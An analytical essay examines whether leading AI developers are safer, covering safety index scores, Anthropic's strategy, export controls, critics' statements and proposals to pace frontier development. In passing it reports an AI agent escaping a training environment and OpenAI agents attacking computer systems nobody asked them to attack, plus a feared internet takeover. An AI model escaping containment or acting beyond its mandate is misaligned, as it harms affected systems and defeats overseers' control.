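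Rankings can't show whether leaders do enough for safety, because that depends on how large the danger is. The top company in the AI Safety Index has never scored above a C+, and in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Researchers would have to follow many companies as they gained and lost the lead to find out whether becoming a leader makes a company safer, and there are too few such companies.

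People who expect leaders to be safer give four main arguments.

| Argument | What has to be true | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research needs the strongest models | Serious dangers appear only in strong models, and the companies that own them study those dangers | Safety work grows with capability |
| Rivals copy a careful leader | Rivals can see the leader's practices and compete for the same staff and customers | Rivals' practices move towards the leader's |
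| A leader can afford to slow down | The lead is large, and the leader is willing to use it up | Companies delay more when they are further ahead |
| A leading country spreads its rules and values | The country has good rules, and other countries adopt them | Rules spread from the countries with the strongest AI |

### Safety research needs the strongest models

In 2023, Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models. The most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only large models are likely to provide convincing evidence of it.

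Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now makes the point more strongly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares safety research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

These reasons show that safety researchers need access to strong models, but not that a company with strong models will do the research. Anthropic's essay treats the willingness to prioritise safety as a separate requirement. xAI has about half of Anthropic's computing power, yet the AI Safety Index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in 2024, when its compute quadrupled. Anthropic's safety investment has grown with its capability, as we would expect if the argument were right, but no other developer has published the figures needed to check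 whether the same is true of them.

Safety researchers don't need to be first in capability, either. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing anything to the public. The company said it worried about falling far behind the frontier, which it could avoid while being second or third. Outside evaluators such as METR also study models they could not have built themselves.

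The argument can even favour slowing down. If researchers still have a lot to learn from current models, they can do that work before anyone builds stronger ones. Amodei draws this conclusion, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

### Rivals copy a careful leader

Amodei calls this the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that its public risk analyses help outsiders oversee the industry. Anthropic also influences other companies by competing with them for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice.

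In *Anthropic*, notes on the company's 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak objected that the essay never discussed the incentives of founders, funders and employees, which all favour speed, or why other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The recruitment story answers part of that objection, but the only evidence for the story is Amodei's own account.

The AI Safety Index provides a rough test of the race to the top. Six of Anthropic's rivals appear in both the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and five of them raised their scores. xAI's score fell so far that the average gap between Anthropic and the six barely narrowed, from 1.45 points to 1.39. Without xAI, it narrowed from 1.46 to 1.27. These results mildly support the race to the top, although new laws and changes in the index could have produced them too.

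Companies also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. The four highest-rated developers have all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages further loosening. Policies on military work changed in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute found that the highest-rated companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, they gradually joined xAI and Mistral, two of the lowest-rated companies, in seeking defence partnerships.

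A narrower version of the argument fits this evidence better. Rivals copy practices that are easy to adopt or attract staff, such as publishing a safety framework, but don't reliably copy commitments that could delay a product.

Even when other developers copy a careful leader's safety practices, adding another strong competitor speeds up development. Suppose the leader's example cuts the risk from every developer by 20%, but the added competition raises it by 30%. Total risk would then be 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times its original level, or 4% higher. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension" because the race to the top works best for the company in front, and being in front also speeds up the field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

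### A leader can afford to slow down

Anthropic applies this argument to countries. If Chinese developers are level with American ones or just behind, it expects companies on both sides to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments to avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. In May 2026 it said the American lead was "at least several months", and argued that tighter export controls and action against copying American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

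The size of the lead matters a great deal, as the race model also predicts. A three-month delay for safety work would use up half of a six-month lead but only an eighth of a two-year lead.

Export controls, however, widen the lead only over Chinese companies, not American ones. When the race model has several rivals, each one limits the leader's safety to the leader's advantage over that rival divided by the rival's enmity, and the leader chooses the lowest of these limits. Suppose an American leader is 0.1 ahead of a domestic rival with an enmity of 0.5, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 1. The limits are 0.2 and 0.3, so the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and doubling its lead over the Chinese company does not change that. If the domestic rival's enmity were only 0.2, its limit would be 0.5, and doubling the lead over the Chinese company would raise the leader's safety from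 0.3 to 0.5.

The case for export controls as a safety measure therefore depends on which competitor puts the most pressure on the leader. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. If Coxon is right about the domestic rivalry, a larger lead over China would give the two companies less room for caution than Anthropic's paper suggests.

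Leaders do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But it paused because an AI agent had escaped from a training environment, and there is no sign that OpenAI's lead had just grown.

Anthropic has said fairly plainly that its current position isn't enough to make pausing alone worthwhile. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes its view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the deliberation it needs. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. So the argument may hold for a company with a very large lead, but no company has one, and the leaders currently say they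 need their rivals to slow down too.

### A leading country spreads its rules and values

American and Chinese policies both aim to spread the use of AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan promotes the export of American chips, models and software as a package, and China's AI+ Initiative applies AI throughout the economy and the state. Anthropic interprets both as attempts to gain strategic advantage through adoption. President Trump's post "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", which Mills quotes, expresses one view of the contest.

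Technology can carry values, for example in what a model refuses to do. But a country that buys American models doesn't have to adopt American law, and there is little binding federal AI law for it to adopt. The spread of rules so far doesn't fit the prediction. The EU AI Act produced about two-thirds of the recent gains in enforceable AI rules, although most EU members are far behind the United States and China in capability. Those rules spread because EU law binds member states.

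Good national rules haven't yet guaranteed that companies are careful. The three failing grades in the AI Safety Index went to one American, one Chinese and one European developer.

Anthropic has better evidence that American developers are currently more careful than Chinese ones. As of 2025, none of China's 13 top developers had disclosed testing whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than American frontier models. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. These are good reasons to worry about careless developers having strong models, but they don't show that American developers would become more careful with a bigger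 lead.

The part of Anthropic's case about repression and military power doesn't depend on any link between capability and safety. Anthropic fears that advanced AI would let an authoritarian government watch and control its population with the cooperation of fewer people. The country data are consistent with that fear, since China has more documented categories of government misuse of AI than the United States. A policymaker can support export controls for this reason while doubting that they will make American AI safer.

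Anthropic also argues that talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although Anthropic had measured the American lead in months. This is weak evidence against the idea that cooperation must wait for a large lead, though a hotline is a modest form of cooperation.

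### Founders' aims as an explanation

Capability and safety ratings could be correlated even if neither affects the other. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company, so its first place on safety may reflect that concern.

The Anthropic founders' concern about safety and their interest in powerful models also had a common origin. Anthropic explains that several of its founders had worked on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and that the team then led the training of GPT-3. They expected rapid progress, which led them to worry about safety and was also a good reason to start building large models early. A belief that AI will soon be very powerful can therefore make a founder both more ambitious and more careful, so the two can be correlated even if the company's later success plays no part.

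Anthropic alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the correlation is just as strong without it. Meta is the best evidence against explaining the pattern purely by who founded each company, because its capability and its safety score both rose in the first half of 2026 under the same founder and chief executive. But one company's improvement over six months could have many other causes.

If founders' aims explain most of the link between capability and safety investment, who leads matters more than how far ahead they are. Giving more chips to a company with careless owners would then produce stronger models without making the company more careful. A careful company could also become less careful when its leaders change.

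### Trust as a source of capability

A reputation for safety may also help a company become a capability leader. Customers may trust its products more, researchers may prefer to work there, and investors may see it as a better long-term investment. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond in the same way.

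Anthropic's critics describe much the same mechanism when they accuse it of using its safety image to attract investors and employees, though they disagree with Amodei about whether the company deserves that image. If both sides are right that the image attracts them, some of the correlation exists because safety increases capability, which is the reverse of what the claim about capability leaders requires.

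Trust in a company's safety work could bring it a lot of money. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That would pay for about two years of compute at the company's latest rate of spending. It is unknown how much of the money came from trust in Anthropic's safety work, because investors were also buying one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world. The sale set a record despite a well-publicised attack on Anthropic's safety record the day before. Investors may not have cared about the attack, may not have believed it, or may already have decided to invest.

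The timing of customers' and recruits' moves between companies would be better evidence. If they regularly moved to a company after it improved its safety practice, and left after a scandal, that would support the idea that trust builds capability. Large customers and governments could then encourage safety through what they buy, but subsidizing capability would not encourage it.

### The case against Anthropic

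The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November 2026. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree about AI and range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. A few, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have links to competitors.

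The Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, Constantin reports.

Some of the people behind Anthropic's high safety rating also signed the statement. David Krueger was on the panel that graded companies for the latest AI Safety Index, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre lead the institute that publishes it. They can consistently believe that Anthropic does more than its rivals and still does too little.

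Amodei had answered similar criticisms from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin's criticisms included Anthropic's compute deals worth $500 billion, its heavy use of compute to speed up AI research, its weaker pause policy, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei replied that the compute deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated the call for a slowdown, and that the policy change gave Anthropic flexibility it needed. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled its lobbying and the comment about second place better, but argued that its sacrifices for safety in the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. The sacrifices included supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, using strict filters against biological weapons, delaying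 its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, but thinks that other considerations compelled it to make several of them. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its priorities than its promises are. But sacrifices can only show that the company gave something up for safety, not that the result is safe enough, which the signatories deny.

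The lobbying charge mainly concerns a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated ideas Anthropic had already published, and that it left out some ideas the company would like to see in law because they were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had said in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress should override state AI laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. Calvin complained that the draft would override important parts of state law while making it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. The critics have the stronger case on this charge, as Amodei's partial concession suggests.

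### Why leaders want shared limits

The leading companies' proposals are some of the best evidence that a lead in capability isn't enough for safety. In September, Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

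A company could keep safety's share of its budget constant, or even raise it, and still fall behind if new models arrive faster than it can make them safe. If making each generation safe takes eight months and a new generation arrives every twelve, safety work finishes with four months to spare. If AI-driven research cuts the interval to six months, safety work falls two months further behind with each generation. A bigger budget helps only if it shortens the eight months, and some of that time may be spent watching how models behave in use.

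Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic could take only one of them alone:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In November, Amodei outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing development, arguing that this is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

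Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They credit competition with driving progress and preventing concentrations of power, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

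OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a leader is far enough ahead to be careful, because such a company could slow down without waiting for others to agree.

The companies also have selfish reasons to want common rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants to impose on others. A shared limit on the pace of development could also preserve the companies' current ranking. These interests are a good reason to examine the details of each proposal. They are a weaker reason to doubt that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it slows down alone, because the race models and the companies' behaviour both support that claim.

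Karpf is especially sceptical about embedded evaluators without government power behind them. If they earned a fifth as much as the highly paid Anthropic staff they worked beside, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as the staff, they would no longer be independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

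Companies may not be free to coordinate even if they want to. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law can deter clearly beneficial safety cooperation. A joint pause is the hardest case because American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

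Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. The leaders' proposals therefore depend on governments, a dependence that the claim about capability leaders usually leaves out. A leading company can still contribute by supporting such a law, even if doing so puts it at some disadvantage.

### What policymakers, funders and employees can infer

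A policymaker can reasonably expect the most capable companies to have more safety staff, tests and published rules than weaker ones. This makes them easier to inspect, but they still need inspecting. A policymaker can't infer that subsidies or export controls will make the favoured companies safer. If a subsidy is meant to improve safety, it should come with conditions, such as a minimum share of research compute for safety that an auditor can check. Rules for all frontier developers would also ease competitive pressure from domestic rivals, while export controls leave that pressure in place.

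A charitable funder can infer that access to strong models helps safety research. Paying for independent researchers to get that access may achieve more than relying on developers to do the work. A company's high rating doesn't show that its safety research is already well funded, since only Anthropic has published a figure. An investor who buys shares in the top-rated company is paying for capability as well as safety, and mostly for capability if Anthropic's 6% is typical.

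Someone choosing between job offers can use the ratings to compare employers, and the gap between Anthropic and xAI is too large to dismiss as noise. The ratings are much weaker evidence about whether taking the job would reduce the danger. That depends on what the person would work on, who would otherwise do it, and how much the company speeds up its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that employees who help to scale up AI "are doing something wrong". Amodei thinks that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. The correlation between capability and safety ratings would look the same whichever of them was right, so it can't settle the disagreement. An applicant who turns down an offer over safety loses nothing by telling the company why, and if Amodei is right about recruitment, doing so may change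 what the company does.
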